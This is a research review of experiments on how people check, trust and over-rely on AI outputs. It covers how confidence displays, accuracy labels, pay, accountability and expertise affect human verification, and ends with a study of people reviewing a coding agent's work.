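The best evidence that people check less when an AI seems sure comes from *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). In the study, 1,501 people each classified 30 statements as true or false. Next to each statement, they saw a probability that it was true, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability were true. Participants could use outside sources. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and their chance of winning another $20 rose with their accuracy.

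Agarwal and colleagues measured effort by the time spent on each statement, clicks on a link to a Google search, and whether participants said they had used an outside source. On average, people spent 47 seconds on a statement, clicked the link for 36% of statements and reported using a source for 64%. Many of them evidently searched without using the link, so counting clicks alone would have missed much of their checking.

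Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's figure was 100% than when it was 50%. The other two measures showed a similar pattern. Most of this reduction was sensible, because the figures were accurate. In the search model, an error rate of zero justifies no checking. Some of the remaining time must have gone on reading the statement and entering an answer.

A second experiment, with 2,000 people, tested how this reduction affected their accuracy. Participants saw the AI's probability that a statement was true for some statements, but for others they learned only that about 65% of all the statements were true. The table gives the effect of showing the AI's probability. Its last column is an estimate of how often people would have been right if they had relied only on what they found out for themselves.

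| AI's figure for "true" | Time per statement | Clicks on the search link | Accuracy of people's own information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −4.4 seconds | −3.9 points | −2.7 points |
| 25% to 75% | −1.0 seconds | −1.9 points | +0.2 points |
| Above 75% | −7.0 seconds | −8.0 points | −0.3 points |

Checking fell most for statements that the AI rated as probably true, yet the quality of people's own information about these statements barely changed. The only drop in quality that is clearly different from zero was 2.7 points, for statements rated as probably false. People therefore seem to have skipped mostly searches that would have taught them little.

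This estimate assumes that people who spend the same time, click the same link and report the same use of sources learn the same amount, whether or not they can see the AI's figure. The circuit board experiment casts doubt on this, because people uncovered as much of each board when a robot had already inspected it but found fewer defects. If a confident figure also makes people read less attentively, the last column understates the harm.

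### Why people still gave the AI too little weight

In the first experiment, participants classified 73.5% of statements correctly. They would have got 73.3% right by always following the AI. These overall percentages don't show the difference between statements on which the AI was sure and those on which it was unsure. The next table uses the curve that Agarwal and colleagues fitted to participants' answers.

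| AI's figure for "true" | Right by following the AI | Right in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People's own research helped when the AI was unsure, but they overruled it too often when its figure was closer to 0% or 100%. At least part of the accuracy they lost in those cases came from how they combined their own findings with the AI's figure, rather than from checking too little.

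People might overrule the AI because they underrate it or because they overrate themselves. To separate the two, Agarwal and colleagues compared participants' final estimates with those of an ideal reasoner who had the same information. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own findings would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with only 0.1 points for correcting their distrust of the AI. Participants' raw answers also suggest overconfidence, since 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true.

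A simplified version of the model shows how this works. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, and the AI's figure favours "true" by 4 to 1, while a participant's own search favours "false" by 2 to 1. If the two are independent, she should still favour "true" by 2 to 1. But on average, participants judged as if the odds from their own evidence were raised to the power 1.6 and the AI's odds to the power 0.8. Both then become about 3 to 1, in opposite directions, so she would be undecided.

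In an earlier experiment that Agarwal and colleagues discuss, by contrast, radiologists judged their own information fairly well but gave the AI far too little weight. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overrate themselves and be more open to advice. If so, telling professionals how accurate an AI is might help them more than it helped the participants in the later experiment.

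The AI in Loconte and colleagues' experiment gave a confidence figure with each verdict. Surprisingly, participants departed from the verdict *more* when the figure was higher, especially if the verdict was that the writer was lying. Participants also overestimated how well they could detect lies, which partly explained this result. The researchers point out that people generally assume others are honest, and that accusing someone of lying has negative social consequences.

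The scale itself could produce some of this effect. The AI's figures ran from −50 (surely a lie) to 50 (surely true). If participants answered on the same scale and the researchers measured the distance between the two answers, someone who answered at random would differ from the AI by about 45 points on average when its figure was 45, but by only 25 when its figure was 0. That can't explain why participants resisted accusations more, since the scale is symmetrical. The researchers also assigned the confidence figures at random, so a high figure did not mean that the AI was more likely to be right, and participants lost nothing by ignoring it.

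### How the form of the display affects checking

Designers can show a model's confidence in a whole answer, in each step of its argument or in single words. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared these options in an experiment with 192 people. Each participant saw eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model, four right and four wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. The rest saw either one percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each supporting or opposing argument, or shading on the words the model was least certain about.

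The diagram reduced checking, as the logs of links and searches show.

| | No uncertainty shown | Diagram of arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link | 56% | 32% |
| Searched the web | 34% | 25% |
| Accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong | 52% | 52% |
| Final answer was right | 66% | 65% |

The diagram's effect would not have shown up in a study that recorded only final answers. The shaded words, by contrast, did not significantly change clicks or searches, but people who saw them agreed with the AI more often (73% of the time instead of 67%).

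The diagram may have reduced checking without increasing errors because it mainly discouraged searches on answers that were right anyway. People who saw it searched the web on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. People given no uncertainty information searched on 34% of questions overall, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. People with the diagram also clicked links more often when the AI was wrong (20% of the time, compared with 12% when it was right). The click figures are less reliable, however, because these two rates average 16%, half the overall rate that the paper reports for the same group.

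A single percentage for the whole answer had a similar but weaker effect. People who saw it said they had searched on 51% of the questions the AI got wrong and 40% of those it got right, though they did not search significantly less overall.

Better-aimed searches did not make people more accurate. The researchers suggest that the questions were too hard and that the model's confidence figures were often too high. One participant reported verifying every answer carefully and feeling very confident, but got half of them wrong.

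### More research without more detection

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave people far more time to check. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could have answered these from their own knowledge. The researchers told participants that the AI, a version of GPT-4, was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

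For each question, participants gave a probability for each of two possible answers, saw the AI's answer with its reasoning, and revised their probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and revised their probabilities again. Half also received a list of questions from the same AI, meant to help them test its answer.

After the research, participants had become more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. They moved towards its answer more when it was right, so they could tell right from wrong answers to some extent. But the group with the list was right 73% of the time, and the group without it 74%. Each person spent roughly 16 hours researching the 48 questions and ended up no more accurate than someone who had accepted every answer without reading it.

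Finding no error in an answer is some reason to trust it more, and how much more depends on how likely the search was to expose an error. Suppose a participant starts with 75% confidence in the AI's answer and would need an hour on average to find an error if there is one. In 20 minutes, she would find 28% of errors. Her confidence should rise to 81% if she finds none and drop to zero if she finds one, so her average confidence in *wrong* answers should fall from 75% to 58%. The real participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose. They may have overestimated how thorough their searches were, or read ambiguous material as support for the AI. Sources that are easy to find may also be misleading on the questions that the AI gets wrong.

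Participants' own explanations fit the first two of these possibilities. One participant was fully confident in a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". The lists did not solve this problem. Legal, medical and language experts judged that, when the AI was wrong, only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

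Every participant knew that the AI was usually right, so the experiment cannot show how much this cue contributed. A group without the cue might have become just as confident. The experiment does show that time spent on research is a poor measure of how many errors reviewers find, at least when they lack the knowledge to recognise an error.

Recchia and colleagues found another sign of this when they reanalysed an earlier experiment, in which people questioned a language model before answering test questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. Longer conversations probably did not cause the mistakes, since people ask more about questions they find hard. But anyone who took the number of messages as a sign of careful oversight would have ranked the conversations in the wrong order.

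### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

If reviewers struggle to find evidence of an error, the AI could find it for them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) with people who rated whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. They built an AI assistant that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence figure. They then showed different parts of its output to different groups of about 72 raters each.

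The main analysis used 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. Its verdict was right on only about 60% of them, and raters who saw the confidence figure also saw the word "low" beside it. When the verdict was wrong, raters who saw the verdict and the confidence figure did worse than unassisted raters, as did those who saw the full display. A low confidence figure was therefore not enough to stop over-reliance, though it should have clearly signaled a need to check carefully.

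Raters who saw only the search results and quotations did better. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, they were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% for unassisted raters. When it was wrong, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 62%, so the material did not mislead them. The full display helped even more when the verdict was right (84%), but it lowered accuracy when the verdict was wrong, which cancelled out most of the benefit.

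These results changed as raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on all sentences rose from 75% to 83%. Search results and quotations no longer helped. The full display, including the verdict and confidence figure, now reduced the odds of a correct rating by about 27%.

Jain and colleagues measured accuracy but not how hard raters checked. Raters who saw a verdict may have stopped reading sooner, or they may have read just as much and interpreted what they read in the verdict's favour. Logs of which quotations they opened would help distinguish these two possibilities.

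In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, on questions where the AI's confidence was low. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%. It rose by 17 points when the AI was right, but the 5-point rise when the AI was wrong was not statistically significant. The second answer thus mostly helped people adopt good suggestions and did little to help them catch bad ones.

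### Learning the AI's accuracy from experience

Reviewers could ignore every label and rely on their own experience. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had a good opportunity to do this, because they saw the true answer after every statement. They worked faster as they went on, but their accuracy at each level of the AI's confidence hardly changed, and they remained overconfident despite the feedback.

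Kovach and colleagues did not show participants the right answers, so the group with no accuracy information could judge the AI only by comparing its answers with their own impressions of 160 faces. On average, they guessed that its accuracy was 67%, which was too low, though they may have held this view before the experiment instead of learning it there. Even when the AI contradicted an estimate they were sure of, they gave its next answer almost as much weight as before.

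In Cymek and Manzey's experiment on chemical products, people checked less with experience, but they were following a human colleague, not an AI. No experiment in this section compared reviewers who learned an AI's accuracy by using it with reviewers who read the same figure on a label.

At work, reviewers learn about errors mainly by finding them, so their experience is a biased guide to the system's accuracy. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of drafts. A reviewer who catches every error has a 12% chance of seeing none in her first 20 drafts. If she spends only a minute on each draft and catches 18% of errors, as in the search model's starting example, the chance is 70%. A careless reviewer will therefore often conclude that the system is excellent and check even less. Regular audits would correct this impression if reviewers were shown the results.

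### Stating how accurate earlier reviewers were

None of these experiments told participants how accurate earlier human reviewers of the AI's outputs had been, so they don't show how that information affects checking. Zhong and colleagues' second study came closest. It stated the accuracy of fictional clinicians but gave participants nothing to look up.

The figure would also be hard to interpret. Suppose an AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 outputs and the label reads "Reviewers make the right call 93% of the time", which means they make 70 mistakes. If they made all 70 by rejecting correct outputs, every accepted output is correct, but if they made all 70 by accepting wrong ones, 7.2% of accepted outputs are wrong. The adviser in the grants office sees a draft that a colleague has already accepted, so the same label could justify anything from no checking to almost 11 minutes of it. It would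 be more useful to show her the share of accepted outputs that later proved wrong.

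## Experiments on stakes, pay and expertise

Participants in most of the experiments so far could lose only a few cents by answering wrongly, and few knew much about the subject. A professional reviewer may have far more to lose and know far more. The search model predicts that people check for longer when the stakes are high, and often for less time when they are skilled. Several experiments have tested how stakes and skill affect people's behavior, though most again recorded which answers people accepted, not how hard they checked.

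### The effort of checking and the reward for it

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people often accept wrong AI answers because checking them doesn't seem worth the effort. They ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze after seeing a simulated AI's answer. The first four experiments measured over-reliance. The researchers did not measure checking directly, but participants could verify an exit only by tracing a route to it.

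Some participants saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its route. Highlighting the route reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, where following a line was much less work than finding one, but not in easy mazes, which people could solve themselves with little effort. Written directions such as "left, left, up" were harder to follow and gave no clear benefit. In one version, the line turned blue after passing through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but with so few people, the true rate could be as high as 18%.

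In the fourth experiment, 114 people working on hard mazes earned 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the task and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when paid more. The published estimates appear to be differences in log-odds. If so, someone who would accept half of the wrong answers for 1 cent would accept about 28% of them for 50 cents (95% interval 19% to 40%). Highlighting the route, which made errors easier to see, had a larger effect than the pay increase and would lower the same person's acceptance rate from 50% to about 8% (3% to 15%).

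In the last experiment, people could earn 100 credits, worth at most 10 cents, if they saw only the AI's answer, or fewer credits if they also saw its route. They were willing to pay for easier checking, giving up more credits for the route in harder mazes, and more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

### When correcting an error takes extra work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people a task closer to office work. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. They thought an AI had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had written them. The main results cover the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

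Half of the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as incorrect. This group missed more errors than participants who only had to click, but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% in the other group, and this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics.

As in the film-review experiment, the effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. In an office where the AI is wrong in only 10% of drafts, the same two changes would raise accuracy, even though reviewers would let more errors through.

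The requirement made rejecting a figure more work but left the work of checking it unchanged. Dev, who rejected the draft about the grant deadline because the phrasing seemed odd, could not have typed in the right date without opening the notice. Under the requirement, someone like him would have to either check the draft or accept it, and final answers cannot show how many people did each. In the search model, extra repair work shortens the justified check most when little is at stake. If a repair takes 40 minutes instead of 10, the justified check is 1.6 minutes shorter when a missed error wastes two hours, but only 0.3 minutes shorter when it wastes ten.

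Beck and colleagues propose dividing the work so that one group judges the suggestions and another corrects the ones the first group rejects. Rejecting a suggestion would then take a reviewer no more effort than accepting it.

### Why pay mattered in the mazes but not in the tables

Half of the participants in *Bias in the Loop* also learned that the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus of £0.75. The bonus had no meaningful effect on over-reliance, under-reliance or accuracy. The experiment was much larger than the one with mazes, so it probably didn't miss a meaningful effect by chance. But the two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the results.

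| | Mazes | Emissions tables |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for accuracy | 50 cents instead of 1 cent for every correct answer | £0.75 for the most accurate 10% |
| Comparison | Same people at both rates | Different people with and without the bonus |
| What a check required | Tracing a route | Finding the right cell and sometimes knowing the reporting rules |
| Outcome | Acceptance of wrong answers | Acceptance of wrong answers, rejection of right ones, accuracy |
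| Effect of higher pay | Fewer wrong answers accepted | No meaningful change |

The rewards differed greatly in size. Someone with an average chance of winning the bonus could expect 7.5 pence from it for the whole task, which took about nine minutes. Even if getting one more table right had doubled her chance, it would have added only 7.5 pence on average. A correct maze paid 49 cents more at the higher rate than at the lower one. Maze participants also experienced both rates, a design Vasconcelos and colleagues chose because people judge a reward against a reference point.

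Higher pay can make reviewers try harder, but it doesn't give them the knowledge a task requires. The mazes required no special knowledge, whereas catching some errors in the emissions task required knowing the reporting rules. In that task, participants caught 82% of slips such as two swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the reporting rules. A larger bonus might have helped with the first two kinds of error. It would probably not have helped with the third unless it led people to study the rules, which were on the screen.

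Beck and colleagues think that participants were already trying hard, and some participants wrote to say how motivated they were. But participants spent about as long on tables with a wrong figure (54 seconds) as on tables with a right one (55 seconds), so they did not focus their effort where it was most useful.

Each of these differences would make the bonus less effective than the pay for mazes. Neither experiment separated them, so we can only infer how much each one contributed. The failure of a small, unlikely bonus is also weak evidence about how a reviewer would behave if she could lose her job over an error.

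### Answering to someone else

A reviewer may care less about money than about having to explain an error to her manager. Visible flags restored fact-checking in the headline experiments, and individual feedback ended loafing in the simulated chemical plant. Both experiments measured checking or requests for it.

Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, studied whether accountability changes how people use advice. Participants estimated the value of a house from photographs, property details and the prices of similar houses. They then saw an estimate from an algorithm or a human estate agent and gave a final figure. Some had to decide whether to sell the house, while others reported its value on a loan application, where they could expect someone to question it.

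The outcome was the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from her first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who starts at $300,000, reads an estimate of $340,000 and settles on $310,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. This measures acceptance rather than effort, since participants could reconsider the prices of similar houses without the researchers knowing.

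Some participants also saw a high but imperfect accuracy rate for the source of the advice. When people were deciding whether to sell, the rate increased the weight they gave to both the agent and the algorithm. When they were reporting to a lender, it still increased the weight they gave to the agent but had much less effect for the algorithm. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people who expect scrutiny look at an accuracy rate more critically, and that an imperfect rate then reminds them that the algorithm makes mistakes.

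The comparison does not isolate the effect of accountability, because an owner who wants a loan also has a reason to prefer a high valuation. Another limitation is that participants only imagined owning the house.

Another result suggests that accountability does not always encourage checking. People who were given no accuracy rate relied *more* on the algorithm when reporting to a lender than when deciding whether to sell. In a further experiment, people preferred the algorithm to the agent more strongly when asked to be objective than when asked to be accurate. They may have seen the algorithm's estimate as easier to defend.

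Reviewers could also use an agreement cue to defend their decisions. If the adviser in the grants office has to justify the date to her manager, she might open the notice, or she might just point out that nine colleagues accepted the draft. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite research in which accountable auditors justified their conclusions more thoroughly when they did not know their audience's views. A label that shows colleagues' verdicts removes some of that uncertainty. Accountability might therefore increase checking less when the label is on the screen, but this is an inference, as the experiment had no such label.

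### Teachers and a wrong grade

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a grade of 5 out of 10 for an exercise in their own subject. They told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had given the grade. The grade was always wrong, and a checklist showed which of the student's five answers were right. For about half the teachers, four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8 and 5 was too harsh. For the rest, only one was right, so the fair grade was 2 and 5 was too lenient.

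The outcome was the distance between the fair grade and the teacher's final grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

| Suggested grade | Average distance: "colleague" label | Average distance: "AI" label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected a harsh grade less when they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the distance 22% larger, based on an adjusted difference of 0.30 relative to 1.38. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20, or 14%. Adjusting for teachers' characteristics should change the estimate little in a randomised experiment this large, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

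The label made no clear difference for lenient grades. Under either label, teachers' final grades were on average almost 2 points away from the fair grade, further than for harsh grades. Some teachers may have thought that a student with one right answer deserved more than a 2. In their comments, teachers mentioned illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances as reasons for discretion.

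The experiment measured final grades, but not whether teachers checked the grade they were shown. Checking was easy, because teachers only had to count the right answers on a list. Those who left the 5 in place may have skipped the list, or read it and still deferred to the grade. The teachers had nothing to lose, since the student was fictional and the researchers offered only a €0.50 charity donation for each completed survey.

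The AI label had a significant effect on how teachers under 51 handled harsh grades. The same was true of teachers with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who rated their technological skills highly. The label had no significant effect among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers or those who rated their skills lower.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* goes beyond the evidence when it describes younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The estimates compare how each group treated the AI's grade with how it treated a colleague's, so a group could show a large difference only because it corrected colleagues' grades especially well. Goulas and colleagues themselves advise caution about the differences between groups because some confidence intervals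 overlap.

The teachers deferred to the AI even though they rated it as less fair, competent and accountable than a colleague, as Megalokonomou points out in Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. The paper attributes most of the effect to a belief that a harsh AI was able, but it also reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both scenarios. They gave these ratings after grading, when some may have wanted to justify what they had done. The evidence for this explanation is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the effect.

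### Knowing the subject

The teachers' subject knowledge, familiarity with technology and confidence could each have affected their grading. Researchers often call all three "expertise", but each can affect a review differently.

Subject knowledge lets reviewers recognise errors that others would miss, such as the figures that broke the emissions rules, but it can also make them resist good advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 223 dermatologists rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, then saw an AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers told them all that the AI was 80% accurate and made it wrong on five images. They measured how the dermatologists changed their judgements, not whether they checked the AI's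 work, and the dermatologists had no records to consult.

Dermatologists switched to the right answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where they were wrong and the AI was right, and to the wrong answer in 82 of the 569 cases (14%) where they were right and the AI was wrong. Including a few changes against the AI's advice, the net gain was 54 correct decisions out of 5,352. This raised their accuracy by one percentage point to 65%, although they would have reached 79% by always following the AI. The scoring slightly understates the AI's influence because it counted ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong, so a change from "benign" to "unsure" about a malignant lesion did not count as an improvement.

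Dermatologists with more experience trusted the AI less and gave its advice slightly less weight. They resisted both right and wrong advice more. Before seeing the AI's rating, however, dermatologists with more than five years of experience were right on 64.1% of images, and those with five years or less on 63.5%. The experienced doctors' greater resistance was therefore probably not due to better judgement of the images.

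Other professionals have also made too little use of AI. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared how experienced tutors and non-tutors used an AI's help to judge whether tutors had praised students appropriately. The non-tutors followed the AI more consistently and benefited from its generally high accuracy, while the experienced tutors often overrode correct suggestions. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information about the cases did. The researchers conclude that hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it, unless radiologists can learn to use its predictions better.

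These studies compared acceptance or accuracy, so they don't show whether experts check less than other people.

### Knowing the AI and trusting it

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, measured checking directly. They gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a "Web Search" button or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

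Most people either always checked or never did. Eighty-two participants opened web pages other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. After accounting for the factors the researchers measured, about 90% of the remaining variation in whether people opened such pages came from stable differences between people. Which question they were answering made almost no difference. People checked right answers as often as wrong ones, though they checked more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot.

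Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of checking. In the statistical model, an individual's odds of opening an ordinary web page fall to about a fifteenth for each standard deviation increase in trust. Averaged over everyone, the odds fall by a little more than half, because individuals differed enormously in how readily they checked.

Yazan and colleagues describe this as the effect of prior trust, but they asked about trust after the task. Participants who checked the answers probably discovered that the chatbot was often wrong, which could have lowered their trust and may explain some of the correlation. In Pyae's survey, by contrast, trust and checking were almost uncorrelated.

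*Bias in the Loop* avoids this problem for the 1,230 participants who answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week before the task. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors and were less accurate. This is compatible with the result for teachers, who distrusted the AI but deferred to its harsh grades, because a group can distrust an AI on average and still defer to it too much, even if its most sceptical members defer the least.

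Yazan and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with seven terms related to AI and chatbots. Those with higher scores did not check the chatbot's answers significantly more, but they were more often right when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers suggest that this knowledge helps people evaluate what they find. Opening a larger number of ordinary web pages did not make people more accurate.

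The dermatologists' enthusiasm for technology and their sense of control over it did not predict how much they relied on the AI. The teachers' ratings of their own technology skills are harder to interpret, because people who rate themselves highly may be knowledgeable or merely confident.

### Confidence in oneself

Confidence could make a reviewer skip a necessary check, or help her stand by a correct judgement. Agarwal and colleagues found that when people could research statements online, overconfidence did more harm than distrust of the AI. A label showing the AI's accuracy would do little to correct overconfidence.

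When the chatbot in *The Decision to Verify* was wrong, people who felt familiar with the topic were less accurate, while those who were confident in their final answer were more accurate. Familiarity may have made a plausible wrong answer seem recognisable. People reported their confidence in the final answer afterwards, so checking may partly explain their confidence.

Küper and colleagues inferred dermatologists' confidence from how close their first ratings were to either end of the scale. Confidence did not change the relationship between trust and reliance. Confident dermatologists might still have had less reason to look at the image again, but the study did not record whether they did.

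### Whether stakes or expertise change the effect of a cue

High stakes can make people check more overall without making them less responsive to a cue. An experiment on whether stakes change a cue's effect therefore has to compare that effect at high and low stakes. A difference between the two is called an interaction. The same applies to expertise. Several experiments come close to testing this.

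| Experiment | Information or situation | Combined with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices (Aghazadeh and colleagues) | Accuracy rate | Having to report to a lender | Weight of advice | The rate did less for the algorithm |
| Emissions tables (Beck and colleagues) | First three suggestions all right or all wrong | Chance of a bonus | Acceptance and accuracy | No meaningful interaction |
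| Wrong grades (Goulas and colleagues) | "AI" or "colleague" label | Teachers' age, education, subject and technological confidence | Final grade | Some groups seemed more affected, but the differences are uncertain |
| Simulated chemical plant | A partner on the same task | Individual feedback | Checks and failures found | Loafing disappeared |

Saragih and Morrison also combined an accuracy cue with stakes. They gave 218 people hypothetical decisions, such as choosing a film, a taxi route, a medical treatment or a way to escape a bush fire. The algorithm's past performance was equal to a human expert's, better or far better. People were more willing to follow the algorithm when it had done better, and a far better record increased their willingness more for important decisions than for minor ones. But participants only said what they would do and had nothing to check. The decisions also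 differed in ways other than importance. For example, people may want a human's opinion on films for reasons unrelated to the stakes.

This result seems to contradict the one for house prices, where an accuracy rate was less persuasive in the algorithm's favor when people had to answer to a lender, but the figures had different meanings. Saragih and Morrison compared the algorithm with a human expert, so a strong record was a reason to prefer it. An accuracy rate on its own can remind people of the algorithm's errors. Making an important decision for oneself is also different from having to defend one to somebody else.

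The emissions experiment is a weak test because the three early suggestions hardly affected later decisions. Participants also had to notice the errors in those suggestions to learn that the AI was unreliable, and many participants missed errors. A label stating the AI's error rate might have interacted with pay even though seeing the early suggestions did not.

The chemical plant experiment gives the strongest evidence on checking, because the researchers counted checks and randomised the conditions. Accountability would probably also reduce loafing among reviewers who learn that colleagues have already examined a draft. It is less clear that accountability would help reviewers who take their colleagues' approval as evidence that the draft is correct, because wanting to be right doesn't change what they believe.

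None of these experiments combined peers' verdicts on an AI's answer with stakes or expertise, so any conclusion about that combination has to be drawn from separate studies. Experienced dermatologists and tutors gave an AI's advice little weight. They might also discount colleagues' verdicts, or they might respect colleagues more than software. But when a grade was too harsh, the teachers corrected a colleague's grade more than an AI's. However, they saw one colleague's mistake, not several colleagues agreeing with an AI.

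Researchers who test cues and stakes together will need to choose how to measure a change in the cue's effect. In the search model, a false accuracy cue shortens checking by 11.5 minutes at both ordinary and high stakes. That is 93% of checking time at ordinary stakes but 48% at high stakes, where people check for longer without the cue. The data would therefore show no interaction in minutes but a large one in percentages. The number of missed errors, weighted by harm, is a better measure of whether high stakes protect people.

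They will also need many participants. With one result per person, an experiment needs about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a cue that changes checking by a quarter of a standard deviation. If the cue's effects at high and low stakes differ by half that amount, detecting the difference with the same probability takes about 8,000 people, because the experiment must estimate two effects and compare them. An experiment with a few hundred participants that finds no interaction is therefore weak evidence that stakes make no difference.

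## Observation at work, surveys and interviews

Reviewers at work choose when to check AI outputs, usually with other tasks waiting and colleagues who will see the result. Researchers can record what they do or ask them about it. Records are better evidence of how much people check, while people's own accounts can help explain why. Few of these studies randomised anything, so differences between groups often have several possible causes.

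### Supervising an agent that writes code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed laboratory study of 36 people using a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits program files by itself. Each person did six short Python tasks that resembled ordinary programming, in two rounds of three. Each round had one task where the agent's code was correct, one where a defect made an automatic test fail, and one where the code had a defect that the test missed. The instructions warned that the test covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and make corrections before handing the work over.

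The researchers recorded both participants' checking and the errors they caught. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had checked something. The table follows the 71 tasks through the stages of a successful check.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Any check beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
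| A check of something that could go wrong in this particular task | 40 |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects by different routes, one of them simply by reading the code.)

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example did not expose the error, and neither did a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero. An activity log would have counted 23 of the 71 tasks as checked even though participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to look over its own code.

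Even when participants had produced evidence of the defect, they misread it or failed to fix the problem in nine of 35 tasks. By contrast, the AI reviewers in the *Counting the Bandages* simulation corrected every error they looked up.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed the defect (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish the two outcomes.

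Between the rounds, participants learned how well their first three solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%. The share of tasks with some extra checking stayed at about 91%, so their checks had become better targeted. The improvement may also have come from practice, because every participant received this feedback.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

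### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether a visible failure made people more careful afterwards. When the hidden defect came in the very next task, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. These results suggest, but do not establish, that a failure makes reviewers more careful and that a single success makes them relax again.

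The counts are too small to support much of this. The 11 tasks came from six people. Even if the tasks were independent, the 95% intervals would run from 0.2% to 41% for the smaller group and from 29% to 71% for the larger one. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about .03. If participants had fixed one more defect in the smaller group, the p-value would be about .14.

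The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The counts for the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, but the paper gives 40% for all hidden defects that followed a visible failure, which is 14 of 35. A count of 13 of 24 in the larger group, instead of 12, would fit both the 40% and the paper's Fisher p-value of .023, so one case was probably miscounted.

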